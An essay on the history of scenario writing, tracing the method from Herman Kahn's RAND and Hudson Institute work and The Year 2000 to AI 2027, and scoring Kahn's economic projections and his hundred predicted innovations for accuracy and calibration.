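# From Herman Kahn's scenarios to AI 2027: how the method of writing technological futures changed

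## What a scenario is and how the method began

Scenario writing is a way of studying the future through stories. An author starts from the present and describes a chain of possible events that leads to some later state of the world. American military analysts developed the method in the 1950s, chiefly at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that the US Air Force created after the Second World War. Its best-known practitioner, the strategist Herman Kahn, later applied it to civilian subjects, and in 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, a book about the last third of the twentieth century. Companies and governments adopted the method and still use it. In the 2020s, people who expected very capable AI systems within a few years began to write accounts, with dates, of how those systems might arrive. The best known, *AI 2027*, came out in 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo,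 is a former OpenAI researcher.

The two works appeared fifty-eight years apart. The older practice drew many critics in that time, and it is an open question whether the newer authors have answered them or have only developed similar habits, good and bad, independently.

### Scenario, forecast, baseline, branch point

A scenario is a sequence of hypothetical events leading from the present to a stated future situation. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a stated or implied degree of confidence. The baseline is the course of events an author treats as the default and compares any alternatives with. A branch point is an event or decision after which a scenario divides into different endings.

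Suppose an island town depends on one ferry, which carries 2,000 passengers a day in 2026, and the number has been growing by 2 per cent a year. The town planner's baseline assumes that this growth continues, which gives about 2,440 passengers a day in 2036. If she says that there is a 70 per cent chance of more than 2,400 passengers a day in 2036, she has made a forecast, which can be checked that year by counting passengers. Then she writes a scenario. In 2028 the ferry's engine fails in high season, the shopkeepers lose a summer's trade and start a campaign for a bridge, and in 2030 the council votes on it. The vote is the branch point between two endings, one in which the bridge opens and the ferry is scrapped, and another in which the council buys a second ferry.

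The planner can write the scenario without believing that the engine will fail in 2028. She may think the failure rather unlikely and still learn, from writing the scenario down, that the town has no plan for a summer without a ferry. If she adds that the scenario is her best guess at what will happen, it also becomes a forecast, and one that is very hard to get right because every step has to happen.

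Kokotajlo deliberately presents *AI 2027* as a prediction, and told the Lawfare podcast that it is "a scenario forecast". Kahn and Wiener, at least officially, denied that their scenarios were predictions.

Specialists have argued over what "scenario" means for as long as they have used the word. In 1968 a RAND author named Brown complained that each field had its own notion of a scenario and refused to apply the name to any other. For *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) searched the planning literature for sentences beginning "a scenario is" or "scenarios are", found 405, kept the 77 that were definitions, and counted the words in them. They concluded that there was much less confusion than people claimed. The definitions agree that a scenario looks to the future, deals with forces outside the planner's control, is plausible, and takes the form of a narrative. They also tend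 to require that scenarios come in sets of meaningfully different alternatives. That last requirement partly reflects the sample, which leans heavily towards the school of planning that developed at the oil company Shell. Kahn and Wiener's definition, which Spaniol and Rowland think is probably the most widely accepted, describes a single sequence of events and does not require alternatives.

### From RAND to the Hudson Institute

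The Wilson Quarterly's *Has Futurism Failed?* recounts that new weapons took so long to develop that RAND's analysts needed a way to judge what an enemy might be able to do decades ahead. Kahn brought together people from several disciplines to speculate, and for the hydrogen bomb he developed plausible stories of how a crisis or a war might unfold. He became publicly known for this in 1960 with *On Thermonuclear War*, which argued for deterrence and for the ability to strike back after a first attack. INFORMS's *Herman Kahn at RAND* notes that he had left RAND by the time *Thinking About the Unthinkable* followed in 1962.

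The term "scenario" came from show business. Spaniol and Rowland repeat a story that the humorist Leo Rosten suggested it after Hollywood had switched to "screenplay", a word Rosten apparently found undignified. Kahn is supposed to have liked "scenario" because it emphasized making a story rather than forecasting. The anecdote is second-hand, but it fits what Kahn later wrote. The defence-analysis site opanalytics.ca cites a 1966 US Naval War College report in which McHugh noted that war gamers were also starting to use "scenario", alongside or in place of their older term, "general situation".

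Accounts differ on how much credit Kahn deserves for the method. SRI's *Scenario planning* says it is widely attributed to him at RAND, but claims that SRI, a Californian research institute, played an early part in turning it into something businesses could use. RAND's own account names both Kahn and his colleague Olaf Helmer.

Helmer, by contrast, wanted to predict the future. *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World* (Andersson, 2012) describes how Helmer and Theodore Gordon presented what they regarded as a general theory of prediction in 1964. Their Delphi method put questions about future developments to a panel of experts, showed each expert the majority view, invited revisions, and repeated the round until opinions converged. Helmer hoped to treat social and political problems as confidently as physicists treat theirs. RAND therefore had a forecasting programme, a scenario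 practice, and political games in which people played governments, and outsiders did not always distinguish between them.

In 1961 Kahn co-founded the Hudson Institute, which he wanted to be a "high-class RAND". It soon employed at least 80 people, according to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016). Kahn kept publishing on nuclear strategy and advising the Defense Department for a while, but in the mid-1960s he turned to the long-range future in general, including population, economic growth, technology and culture. *The Year 2000* collected five years of this work at Hudson, somewhat hastily by Muehlhauser's account. The book made Kahn the leading figure in what people had begun to call futurology.

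### Kahn and Wiener's case for scenarios

Kahn and Wiener gave their reasons for using scenarios in a short text, "The Use of Scenarios", which the Hudson Institute keeps online. They define a scenario as a fairly detailed account of a made-up chain of events that "could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged", and they list seven uses for scenarios.

They begin with what they call carry-over thinking. People who would agree that 2000 cannot look like 1965 still reason as if it will, because the present is the only world they know in detail. Writing out the years in between makes this habit harder to keep up.

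Kahn and Wiener argue that an analyst with an unfamiliar problem would do better to pick a few detailed versions of it, even arbitrarily, and follow them closely. Otherwise, he can imagine so many versions that none seems especially worth the effort, so he works through none of them and stays with abstractions. On this view, a version can be useful even if it is unlikely. The planner's broken ferry engine, for example, is useful because imagining it helps her notice things about the town.

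An extended scenario also gives the analyst a feeling for the "branching points dependent upon critical choices", which he can explore one after another. Where history offers few examples, a scenario can serve as an artificial case history. This appealed to nuclear strategists, who had no war between two nuclear powers to study. It is probably also the riskiest of the seven uses, because an invented crisis contains only what its author put there, while the record of a real crisis may contradict the analyst's theory.

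The remaining uses of a scenario are more modest: it can dramatise a possibility, show how political, military and psychological factors interact, illustrate in simplified form a principle that real cases obscure, or replay a past event such as Suez with a different outcome. Kahn and Wiener add in passing that scenarios may be of little or no help with the possibilities they leave out.

They then answer two criticisms. One was that only a paranoid personality could think up the plots and provocations in military scenarios. Kahn and Wiener reply that such events happen in the real world and that a planner's duty is to think about how things go wrong. They concede that a given scenario may be paranoid, but say readers have to judge that from its plausibility.

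Other critics thought scenarios were so remote from reality that they could mislead people and so do harm. Kahn and Wiener reply that the scenario "is not used as a predictive device". Because the future is partly unknowable, they argue, a critic can hardly be certain that a given scenario is unrealistic. If some scenarios are unrealistic, the fault lies with those scenarios and not with the method. Even a bad scenario can be useful in discussion, if only because it helps people see why it could not happen.

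This reply is reasonable for a single war-game script, but it is too easy a defense of a whole practice. If a scenario predicts nothing, no later event can count against it, and readers can judge it only by its plausibility. Kahn and Wiener weaken that test in the same text, where they observe that history tends to produce sequences of events that most observers would have found implausible. They also say in *The Year 2000* that they are not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, but Muehlhauser found hundreds of statements in the book that he thought most naturally read as predictions.

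### What the authors of AI scenarios knew of the older work

Resemblances between Kahn's practice and the AI scenarios are easy to find. For example, Kokotajlo makes nearly the same argument about detail as Kahn and Wiener in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun on jasmi.news. He says that going through the future year by year made him ask what companies would do once users started questioning chatbots about their feelings, a question he would not have thought of otherwise.

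Despite the resemblance, Kokotajlo may not have taken his method from Kahn. In an interview, he traces it to an online workshop held by AI Impacts, a small group that tries to forecast the future of AI. Participants wrote short "vignettes" of the future against a timer. Several wrote ordinary fiction with characters, but Kokotajlo wrote a timeline with dates, which grew into a 2021 blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like". He and his co-authors also wrote *AI 2027* period by period, pausing for war games when they reached the strangest months. He does not mention Kahn, though one interview is weak evidence of what he has read.

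His team knew of scenario planning by October 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes testing any AI policy by writing a plausible story in which it works, and calls this "closely related to but distinct from scenario planning". It explains that scenario planners explore many possible futures, while its own exercise tests a single plan, and it compares the exercise to the way generals spell out an invasion. The paper came after *AI 2027*, so it can't show what the team drew on when writing that scenario. The announcement by Kokotajlo and Lifland mentions RAND only because Eli Lifland, a co-author, tops the leaderboard of RAND's present-day forecasting initiative, not in connection with Kahn's scenarios.

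Documents from other groups give firmer evidence of borrowing, although from Kahn's successors rather than from Kahn himself. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (February 2024) recommends scenario planners' methods for questions about AI catastrophe, on the grounds that neither AI experts nor trained forecasters had predicted the field reliably ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, lists the projects that inspired its own AI scenarios: a recent RAND study of emerging technology, Shell's energy scenarios, the socio-economic pathways that climate scientists use, and Kokotajlo's 2021 post.

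Muehlhauser's study comes closest to a direct link between Kahn and *AI 2027*. He examined the record of *The Year 2000* for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving that became a major funder of AI safety work. So someone close to that field had gone through Kahn's predictions nine years before *AI 2027*, though this does not show that the *AI 2027* team had read his study. On this evidence, "shared ancestry" is a fair description of the policy groups' scenarios, but "resemblance" is about as much as one can safely claim for *AI 2027*.

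### Four charges against the older practice

Kahn and Wiener's baseline was what they called a surprise-free projection, which assumed that current trends and expectations would continue and left out dramatic events. They used it to build the "standard world" of 2000, then added eight variations. One criticism is that such a default misleads readers even when its authors know better, because people remember the default and forget the variations. Kahn and Wiener plainly did know better, since they end their defence of scenarios by warning that "we should expect to go on being surprised".

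Another complaint is that nobody kept track of whether the forecasts came true. *The Year 2000* lists a hundred technical innovations as very likely by the end of the century. The assessment Muehlhauser relies on, by Richard Albright, dates from 2002, nineteen years after Kahn's death. If authors say they are not making predictions, word many of their claims loosely and do not go back to check them, they cannot find out whether they are any good at forecasting.

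Detail may also make a scenario more persuasive than it should be. Each event added to a story can only lower the chance that the whole story comes true, yet readers may find the fuller version easier to believe. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) warns of anchoring, in which a first estimate of a risk governs all later ones, and considers it more likely when planners work from a single scenario. The AI Futures Project acknowledges a similar problem in its own work, where writing out one future in great detail makes it easier for the author to imagine than other futures, so the author may overrate its chances. Experiments are needed to measure how strong the effect is in practice.

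The last charge concerns who wrote the forecasts. Andersson describes American forecasting in the 1960s as the product of a small, well-connected network around RAND, the Ford Foundation and the State Department. In 1964 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences set up a group under the sociologist Daniel Bell to think about the country's next twenty-five years. Its members included Kahn, Zbigniew Brzezinski and Samuel Huntington. The journalist Robert Jungk and the peace researcher Johan Galtung founded Mankind 2000 in 1968 to oppose this state of affairs. The organisation alleged that government departments, military establishments or large corporations had ordered and paid for at least four fifths of all work on the future. That is an opponent's estimate and deserves some caution. Mankind 2000 also objected that this work gave only rich countries a future of their own and left poor countries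 to catch up with what rich countries already were.

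## The Year 2000: one standard world and eight variations

A few months before their book came out, Kahn and Wiener described the same method more briefly in "The Next Thirty-Three Years". The article appeared in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), an issue of *Daedalus* that collected the first papers of Daniel Bell's group at the American Academy. Kahn and Wiener begin with a trend that they think has run for centuries, compare it with the events of the twentieth century, attach numbers to it, and arrive at a picture of the world in 2000. They then vary this picture in eight ways.

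### A trend in thirteen parts

Kahn and Wiener call their starting point the "multifold trend" of Western society. They trace every part of it to the same source, the slow shift from religion and custom towards reason and calculation. Put more plainly than they put it, the thirteen parts are:

1. Culture grows more worldly, practical and pleasure-seeking.
2. Elites take on middle-class values, work through bureaucracies, rise by merit and depend on popular support. They may also become more nationalistic.
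3. Scientific and technical knowledge builds up.
4. Societies create permanent institutions for research and innovation, so that change becomes routine.
5. Industry and modern ways of living spread across the world.
6. People get richer and, more recently, have more free time.
7. Population grows.
8. Farming, fishing, forestry and mining employ a smaller share of people.
9. Cities grow and start to merge into giant urban regions.
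10. More people learn to read, and they stay in education longer.
11. Weapons can kill more people.
12. Change gets faster.
13. All of this reaches more and more of the world.

Kahn and Wiener thought all thirteen trends were very likely to continue for at least another thirty-three years, though some might level off after that. They added a list of a hundred expected innovations under the heading of science and technology.

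In *The Year 2000*, a talk at Tufts University that shared the book's title, Kahn traced the trend towards a worldly culture back about a thousand years. He admitted that it had ebbs and flows, which hardly show from a great distance but which anyone caught in one would notice. The article names several movements that ran against the trend, among them the Reformation, Stalinism and Hitler's rule. If Hitler's rule counts as a temporary interruption, the trend can be real and still be of little use for predicting what the next thirty-three years will be like to live through.

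### The century in thirds

Next, Kahn and Wiener divide the twentieth century into thirds and ask what was typical of each. At Tufts, Kahn defended the length of the period. He argued that ten years is too short to do much about the development of a poor country or the state of a city, but that a government that starts now can achieve a good deal in twenty or thirty.

Kahn and Wiener describe what an observer in 1900 would have taken for granted: a world under Western domination, parliamentary government, Christianity on the rise, and a general confidence in progress. For the years from 1900 to 1933, they then list the First World War, the fall of five major dynasties, the Soviet Union, the Great Depression and the first fascist governments, along with the theories of Einstein and Freud. Their list for 1933 to 1966 includes another world war, mass murder on an extraordinary scale, the end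 of the colonial empires, the Cold War and a Chinese atomic bomb. They doubt that any person or research group looking ahead from 1900 or 1933 would have predicted most of this.

Their own list for the last third of the century is different. It contains the continuation of the multifold trend, steady growth in income per head, a further rise for Japan, some relative decline for the United States and the Soviet Union, turmoil in the newly independent countries, and possibly no life-and-death political issues in the older ones. Almost everything on it extends something already under way in 1967. The one exception they acknowledge is what Bell called postindustrial society, in which most people work in services, private firms are no longer the main source of innovation, and the desire to work hard and get ahead weakens.

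So the exercise gives Kahn and Wiener good reason to distrust the projection that follows it. They acknowledge that they have left out the sort of event that dominated the first two thirds of the century.

### The surprise-free projection

The third step is to choose statistical baselines for population, literacy, energy, military strength and gross national product (GNP), the value of everything a country's residents produce in a year. Kahn and Wiener extend these in line with the multifold trend and with what informed people expected in 1967. They define the resulting surprise-free projection as "one that seems less surprising than any other specific possibility".

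A surprise-free projection took account of expert opinion as well as past trends. A simple extrapolation of world population gave about 7.2 billion people in 2000, but most people who studied the subject expected birth rates to fall, so Kahn and Wiener projected 6.4 billion. The actual number was about 6.1 billion, so in this case expert opinion made the projection more accurate.

A projection can be less surprising than every rival and still be unlikely. Kahn and Wiener say that over long periods, often no course of events looks much more likely than the others, so the analyst has to choose almost arbitrarily and to some extent make the predictions up. They also say it would be very surprising if any thirty-three-year period passed without many political and technological surprises.

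The projection rules out major changes in the "old nations", the fifty-five or so countries with a more or less continuous existence since the First World War, from any of these causes:

- invasion, war, civil strife or revolution
- famine, disease, natural disaster or despotism
- economic depression or stagnation
- cheap weapons of enormous destructive power
- a resurgence of communism or a revival of fascism, with the world splitting along lines of race or wealth
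- a Chinese economy growing by 10 per cent a year
- new political dynamism in the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan or Brazil
- a much stronger United Nations or other international body
- new religions, mass movements, or ideas and techniques that people find deeply upsetting

A rough calculation shows how much this leaves out. Suppose ten such disruptions are independent, and each has a 10 per cent chance of happening in thirty-three years. The chance that none happens is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent, which leaves a 65 per cent chance of at least one. The probabilities are invented, and real disruptions are hardly independent, since wars bring famines and depressions bring revolutions. But at least one event on a list can easily be likely to happen even when each is unlikely.

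At least one of the excluded events, China's economic boom, did happen. The Globalist, extending China's trend since 1980, projected growth of nearly 10 per cent a year. Kahn and Wiener had noticed that Chinese communities prospered almost everywhere outside China, and they mention a boom in China with the right growth rate, but only to set it aside.

### The standard world and its variations

Kahn and Wiener build the standard world, their "least improbable" future, by combining the most likely projections into a coherent whole and filling in the detail.

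In the standard world, countries fall into five classes by income per head, from preindustrial, at $50 to $200 a year, to postindustrial, at $4,000 or more. By 2000 the United States, Japan, Canada and most of north-western Europe are visibly postindustrial, and the Soviet Union and Italy have just become so. China, India, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria, with about half the world's people, have partly industrialised. More than nine people in ten live in countries that have escaped the poverty normal in all earlier history, but the absolute gap between rich and poor countries has grown enormously. About half of all Americans live in three urban regions, which Kahn and Wiener half-seriously named Boswash, Chipitts and Sansan. They thought the country rankings optimistic on the whole and said they would not care to defend them in detail.

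The eight variations, which they call canonical, fall into three families.

| Family | State of the world | Variations |
|---|---|---|
| More integrated | Fairly peaceful and prosperous; governments consult one another, control arms and coordinate policy | 1. Aimed at stability<br>2. Aimed at development |
| More inward-looking | Almost as peaceful and prosperous, with little arms control or coordination | 3. Communist movement eroded<br>4. Democratic morale eroded, communism somewhat dynamic<br>5. Europe or Japan dynamic |
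| Greater disarray | Troubled and violent, but without a large war between the main powers | 6. Communist movement eroded<br>7. Communist movement dynamic, democratic morale somewhat eroded<br>8. Europe or Japan dynamic |

The variations differ in how far governments cooperate and which bloc or power has momentum, but their economics is much the same. Kahn and Wiener assume that each of the ten major powers follows more or less the same GNP and population path in every world. They concede that one could reasonably expect an integrated world to grow faster than an inward-looking one, and a world in disarray to grow slowest, but they don't think this is inevitable and don't build it into the scenarios. In all eight worlds, the old nations keep nearly the same borders, trade moves freely across the seas except in wars and great crises, and most of the old nations hardly need armed force to be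 secure.

The planner in the ferry town would be doing something similar if she wrote eight stories about who controls the council and assumed in each that passenger numbers grow by 2 per cent a year. She might learn a lot about the council, but she would not be prepared for a year in which the passengers stopped coming.

Kahn and Wiener stayed close to the surprise-free projection because they wanted worlds that a reader could compare. They warn that no single theme will describe even the next ten or fifteen years, and that real history will probably alternate between several. Beyond the eight variations, the book has a chapter on possible nuclear wars and another on "nightmares", including a major depression and a stagnating world economy. But these come after several chapters on the standard world, which has most of the numbers.

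The standard world seems to have made a stronger impression than the variations. Time's review of the book, *The Shape of Tomorrow*, reported that the authors considered thirty-three years of political stability likely, with the United States and Russia still the only superpowers. That reading had some basis, since the authors themselves described the standard world as a combination of the most likely predictions. In a discussion printed in the same issue of Daedalus, the oceanographer Roger Revelle gave an older example. An official American report of 1935 projected a population of 165 million in 1990, and by 1965 the country already had about 190 million people. The report's organiser had said that the figure held only if the low birth rates of the 1930s continued, but according to Revelle, everybody accepted the number and ignored the condition.

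### How the GNP projections turned out

The projections for national output are the easiest part of the standard world to check, as long as the projected and actual figures are in the same prices. Kahn and Wiener used 1965 dollars.

*The Year 2000* put American GNP in 1965 at about 692 billion dollars, or 3,560 dollars for each of 195 million people. It projected that GNP could reach nearly 4,000 billion by 2000, or less than 1,500 billion if growth was much slower. The high figure is about 5.8 times the 1965 one, and the thirty-fifth root of 5.8 is 1.051, so it implies growth of 5.1 per cent a year over the thirty-five years. The low figure implies 2.2 per cent a year. This gap of about three percentage points makes one economy more than two and a half times as large as the other by 2000.

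American output grew by about 3.5 per cent a year after inflation, multiplying by 3.3 to reach roughly 2,300 billion in 1965 dollars. This was well inside the range, but the range was so wide that it would have been hard to miss. Kahn and Wiener's best estimate, near the top of the range, was much too high.

Ignoring inflation gives the opposite result. Time's *Can The Millennium Deliver?*, written about two years before 2000, reported that Bell's group had predicted an American GNP of 3.6 trillion dollars, some 5 trillion below the actual figure. Time named no price base, but it seems to have compared a forecast in 1965 dollars with an outcome in late-1990s dollars. Prices had risen a little more than fourfold in between, so the actual figure of about 8.6 trillion was worth only about 2 trillion in 1965 dollars. The forecast was therefore far too high, and even by 2000 GNP had not come close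 to it.

For Japan and the Soviet Union, it is safer to compare each country with the United States in the same year. This removes most of the distortion from inflation, but the result still depends heavily on the exchange rate. *Relative Capability of Major Powers in the International System, 1950-1995* uses the exchange rates of the time and puts Japan's 1960 GNP at 7.6 per cent of America's. The Globalist, using World Bank data, gives 37 per cent for the same year, probably because that series values the yen at its much higher 1990s rate. Either series can be used to follow Japan's rise, but it would be a mistake to take the starting figure from one and the final figure from the other.

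Kahn and Wiener placed Japan in the richest group of countries for 2000 and, according to Time's review of the book, expected it to rise from fifth to third among industrial powers by then. Japan reached third place early. Its GNP at current exchange rates rose from 12.2 per cent of America's in 1965 to 36.7 per cent in 1977, helped somewhat by a stronger yen. By the end of the 1980s it was about level with the Soviet Union's, according to *World Power Center Shifts Toward Pacific Rim, Study Says*, a Christian Science Monitor article on a RAND study. By 2000 Japan had the world's second-largest economy at market exchange rates. The 1967 projection was too cautious about Japan, although the country moved up to second place partly because the Soviet Union no longer existed.

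Kahn and Wiener's standard world for 2000 includes a Soviet Union, which by then no longer existed. They put Soviet income at around 1,500 dollars a head in the mid-1960s. With about 230 million people, that makes the Soviet economy half the size of the American one. They projected 350 million Soviet citizens in 2000 with an average income above 4,000 dollars, more than Americans had in 1965. *15 countries ranking high in GNP*, a table from the later 1980s by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, puts American GNP at 4,222 billion dollars and Soviet GNP between 1,670 and 2,230 billion, or 40 to 53 per cent of the American figure. If those estimates are anywhere near right, the Soviet Union had gained little or nothing on the United States in twenty years, though the wide range suggests that outsiders did not really know how large the Soviet economy was. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Statistical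 Abstract of the United States* (2000) records that the country broke up into fifteen independent states in 1991, so the projection for 2000 cannot be compared with an actual Soviet GNP.

Two of the eight variations include an eroded communist movement, which is about as close as the scheme comes to the events of 1989 to 1991. Even in those two, under Kahn and Wiener's common assumptions, the Soviet Union keeps roughly its old borders and grows roughly along its standard path.

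### The standard world reissued

Kahn and his colleagues went on producing standard worlds. Kahn and Martel (1974) wrote *Hudson Standard World #1* for the Hudson Institute's Corporate Environment Program. It presented the first of ten alternative projections for 1975 to 2000. A copy ended up in the files of Richard Cheney, then an aide to President Ford.

Kahn and Martel call their projection surprise-free and "largely business-as-usual", and tell readers to treat it as a way to bring out disagreements, not as a prediction. They say some of their colleagues at Hudson held significantly different views. They add that they would not be surprised if things turned out differently, but would be much less surprised if things went more or less as described. This is hard to distinguish from a forecast made with modest confidence.

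Kahn and Martel had updated the baseline to include the oil price rise of 1973, the countries that oil had enriched, and a "fourth world" of about 900 million people whom more expensive imports were making poorer. *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study for the Club of Rome, had warned that population and output could not go on growing exponentially. Kahn and Martel agreed that both would level off, but thought this would happen through wealth and city life, without famine or exhausted resources. They expected population growth to peak between 1975 and 1985. World output would grow by perhaps 6 per cent a year for a decade, faster than the 5 per cent of 1950 to 1970, and its growth would then slow over a century or two. Output would reach about $10 trillion in 1985 and $15 to $20 trillion in 2000, in 1974 dollars.

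Growth slowed sooner than Kahn and Wiener expected. The world population growth rate had already peaked in the 1960s, and the world economy grew more slowly after 1973.

Kahn and Martel projected a 1985 GNP of 120 billion dollars each for Mexico and Poland, which they say would be 6 per cent of America's and 12 per cent of Japan's or the Soviet Union's. That implies about 2,000 billion for the United States and 1,000 billion for each of the other two. American prices roughly doubled between 1974 and the mid-1980s, so the 4,222 billion in the Japanese ministry's table is about 2,100 billion in 1974 dollars. The American projection was therefore very good. The Soviet projection was too, as far as anyone could tell, since half of the American total lies within the ministry's range for the Soviet Union.

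Kahn and Martel's forecast for Japan was the one that missed. They thought Japan likely to overtake the United States in GNP per head by 1985. In the ministry's table, Japan has 37 per cent of American GNP and half as many people, so its income per head is only about three quarters of the American level. The RAND study that The Christian Science Monitor described had moved the expected date to 2010. In the Globalist's figures, Japan's economy reached 78 per cent of the size of America's in 1991 but had fallen back to 63 per cent by 2000.

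Kahn's two errors on Japan went in opposite directions. In 1967 he underestimated how soon it would rise. After several more years of extraordinary Japanese growth, he wrote in *The Emerging Japanese Superstate* (1970) that Japan might have the world's largest GNP around the turn of the century. By 1974 he no longer expected this, but he still projected very fast growth just as the boom was ending. These are only two cases, but they are what one would expect from a baseline built on current trends and expectations, which tends to carry recent changes forward.

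Kahn and Martel were again confident of political stability. They found that Europeans accepted existing borders, except the one between the two Germanys and perhaps East Germany's eastern frontier. They thought German reunification very unlikely, but it happened in 1990. In their main text the Soviet Union remains one of the two largest powers after the United States, although they observe in a footnote that Ukraine has its own national identity, and that a Soviet Union under parliamentary government could never hold it and the rest of the old Russian empire together without a secret police.

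## Scoring Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

The hundred technical innovations are the easiest claims in *The Year 2000* to check, because most of them had either arrived by the end of the century or had not, whereas a political theme can be half right for decades.

### The list and its wording

In Daedalus, Kahn and Wiener divide the hundred innovations into three groups. They expected most readers to accept the first twenty-five as progress. These include lasers, better weather forecasts and mechanical substitutes for human organs. The next twenty-five are controversial, and Kahn and Wiener say many people would want governments to restrain or discourage them. Examples are weather control, centralised computer records on individuals, and choosing the sex of a child. Kahn and Wiener included the last fifty because they are interesting and to show how easily one could list a hundred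 innovations that were both almost certain and very significant. These fifty range from home computers and pocket phones to programmed dreams and artificial moons for lighting large areas at night.

Kahn and Wiener expressed different degrees of confidence in their list. In the article, they wrote that innovation in these areas "will almost certainly occur", but used only "likely" in the heading above the list. In the book, they used "very likely" in the heading and "probable" in the text.

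Many of the items are vague too. Only two of the hundred include a price (a television set for under $20 and copies at less than a cent a page). Others combine several claims. One entry covers permanent manned satellites, lunar installations and interplanetary travel. A crew moved into the International Space Station in November 2000, but there was no base on the Moon, so a judge could reasonably mark that entry right or wrong. Roger Revelle made a much better kind of prediction in a discussion printed in the same issue, when he said that the air in 2000 would hold about 25 per cent more carbon dioxide than in 1900. Anyone can check that against measurements, and it was almost exactly right.

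### Albright's panel

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel judge the whole list. Muehlhauser describes the procedure. Eight experts with varied scientific backgrounds, some from industry and some from universities, independently rated the items on a five-point scale:

1. "Bingo": a truly remarkable prediction that has come true.
2. "Okay": a good prediction that has come true.
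3. "Not yet": it might still happen.
4. "Oops": just wrong.
5. "What?": as in "what were they thinking?"

Albright averaged the eight ratings and counted an item as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. Oddly, an item that five judges rate 2 and three rate 3 fails, with an average of about 2.4, although most of the panel thought it had happened, while an item that four rate 1 and four rate 3 passes. Muehlhauser notes that, strictly speaking, one should not average ratings of this kind, but he guesses that it made little difference to the overall picture.

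About 45 per cent of the items were judged accurate. Cheap high-capacity communication and direct satellite broadcasts to homes were among the four best-rated. The four worst-rated included human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for jobs such as mining and excavation. The judges differed greatly over how many of the innovations had occurred. They tended to agree about items with a plain meaning, such as the satellite broadcasts, and to disagree about items like "New techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills", which would probably be true of any thirty-three-year period.

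Albright also sorted the items into nine fields. In computers and communication, about 80 per cent were correct. The other eight fields were infrastructure and transportation, health, materials, defence, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle, and in each of them 50 per cent or less were correct. On a rough count, a fifth of the list concerns computers and communication. If that field had twenty items, sixteen were hits, which leaves 29 hits among the other eighty, or about 36 per cent.

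Albright attributes the difference to trends that people could already see in 1967. The technologies behind computing and communication were steadily becoming cheaper and more capable. Falling costs made further innovation cheaper and let more people contribute, which kept the trends going. He advises forecasters to look for similar trends.

It is hard to know in advance which trends will last. The economist John Kay (1998) looked back at the same list in *the future is not what it used to be*. He argues that anyone in 1966 who projected the past pace of change in materials, transport, drugs and everyday life would have expected far more than happened, and he says the Hudson Institute did this. So those fields had trends to extend as well, but they slowed down. Kay adds that some of the innovations, such as automated grocery stores, were feasible but unwanted. He thinks electronics was the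 one area where projecting the past pace would have been too cautious. That is compatible with Albright's 80 per cent, because a judge who marks pocket phones as a hit does not record how much they came to matter.

The futurist Andy Hines had found accuracy rates of about 67 per cent for forecasts by himself and his colleagues, and was surprised that Albright's figure was so low. He graded the hundred items himself, deliberately applying a strict standard, and got a similar total to Albright's. He found that 49 per cent had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25 per cent had come close. This was not an independent check, because Hines had worked with Albright and knew his result. The total also depends heavily on how strict the grader is, since counting the near misses would raise it to 74 per cent.

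### How sure Kahn and Wiener were

A hit rate of 45 per cent would be excellent if the hundred forecasts were all long shots, but very poor if they were near-certainties. Forecasts should therefore be judged on calibration, which is how closely the stated confidence matches the share of claims that come true.

Kahn and Wiener say that, for each item, one can find responsible opinion that there is "a great likelihood" of the innovation before 2000, usually long before, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser considers two readings of this. On the stronger one, they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to come true. On the weaker one, they agreed only that 90 to 95 of the items had a great likelihood, which might mean anything from 65 to 90 per cent each.

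Muehlhauser finds it hard to believe that Kahn and Wiener were so sure of such radical and specific items, but he prefers the stronger reading because of a second list in the book. It contains twenty-five "less likely" possibilities, which they describe as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Odds between one to five and five to one correspond to probabilities between about 17 and 83 per cent. Muehlhauser reasons that if every item on the main list was more likely than every item on this one, Kahn and Wiener must have given each of the hundred a probability above 83 per cent.

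This argument relies heavily on a casual phrase. Kahn and Wiener may have meant only that the twenty-five were less likely on the whole, in which case the two ranges could overlap. Still, "almost certainly" in the Daedalus article supports Muehlhauser's reading, and he is probably right. Even on the weaker reading, the lowest figures allowed, ninety items at 65 per cent each, would give 58 or 59 hits, well above the 45 that Albright's panel found.

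Muehlhauser compares this with experiments in which untrained people answered general-knowledge questions of medium or high difficulty. When they said they were 90 per cent sure, they were right 70 to 80 per cent of the time. On the stronger reading, Kahn and Wiener did much worse, though Muehlhauser thinks good calibration is probably harder when forecasting decades ahead.

### The Brier score

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is a standard way to measure such errors. Each forecast is a probability between 0 and 1, and each outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The ferry town's planner, who gave a 70 per cent chance of more than 2,400 passengers a day, would score (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if that happened and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it did not. Someone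 who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Suppose Kahn and Wiener gave every item a 90 per cent chance. Each hit then scores 0.01 and each miss scores 0.81. With 45 per cent hits, the average is

0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.0045 + 0.4455 = 0.45

This is much worse than the score of 0.25 that a person with no knowledge of technology could have got by giving each of the hundred innovations a 50 per cent chance. The table also shows the scores for lower levels of confidence, and for the 74 per cent hit rate that results from counting Hines's near misses as hits.

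| Confidence in every item | Score with 45% hits | Score with 74% hits |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| 78% | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| 65% | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

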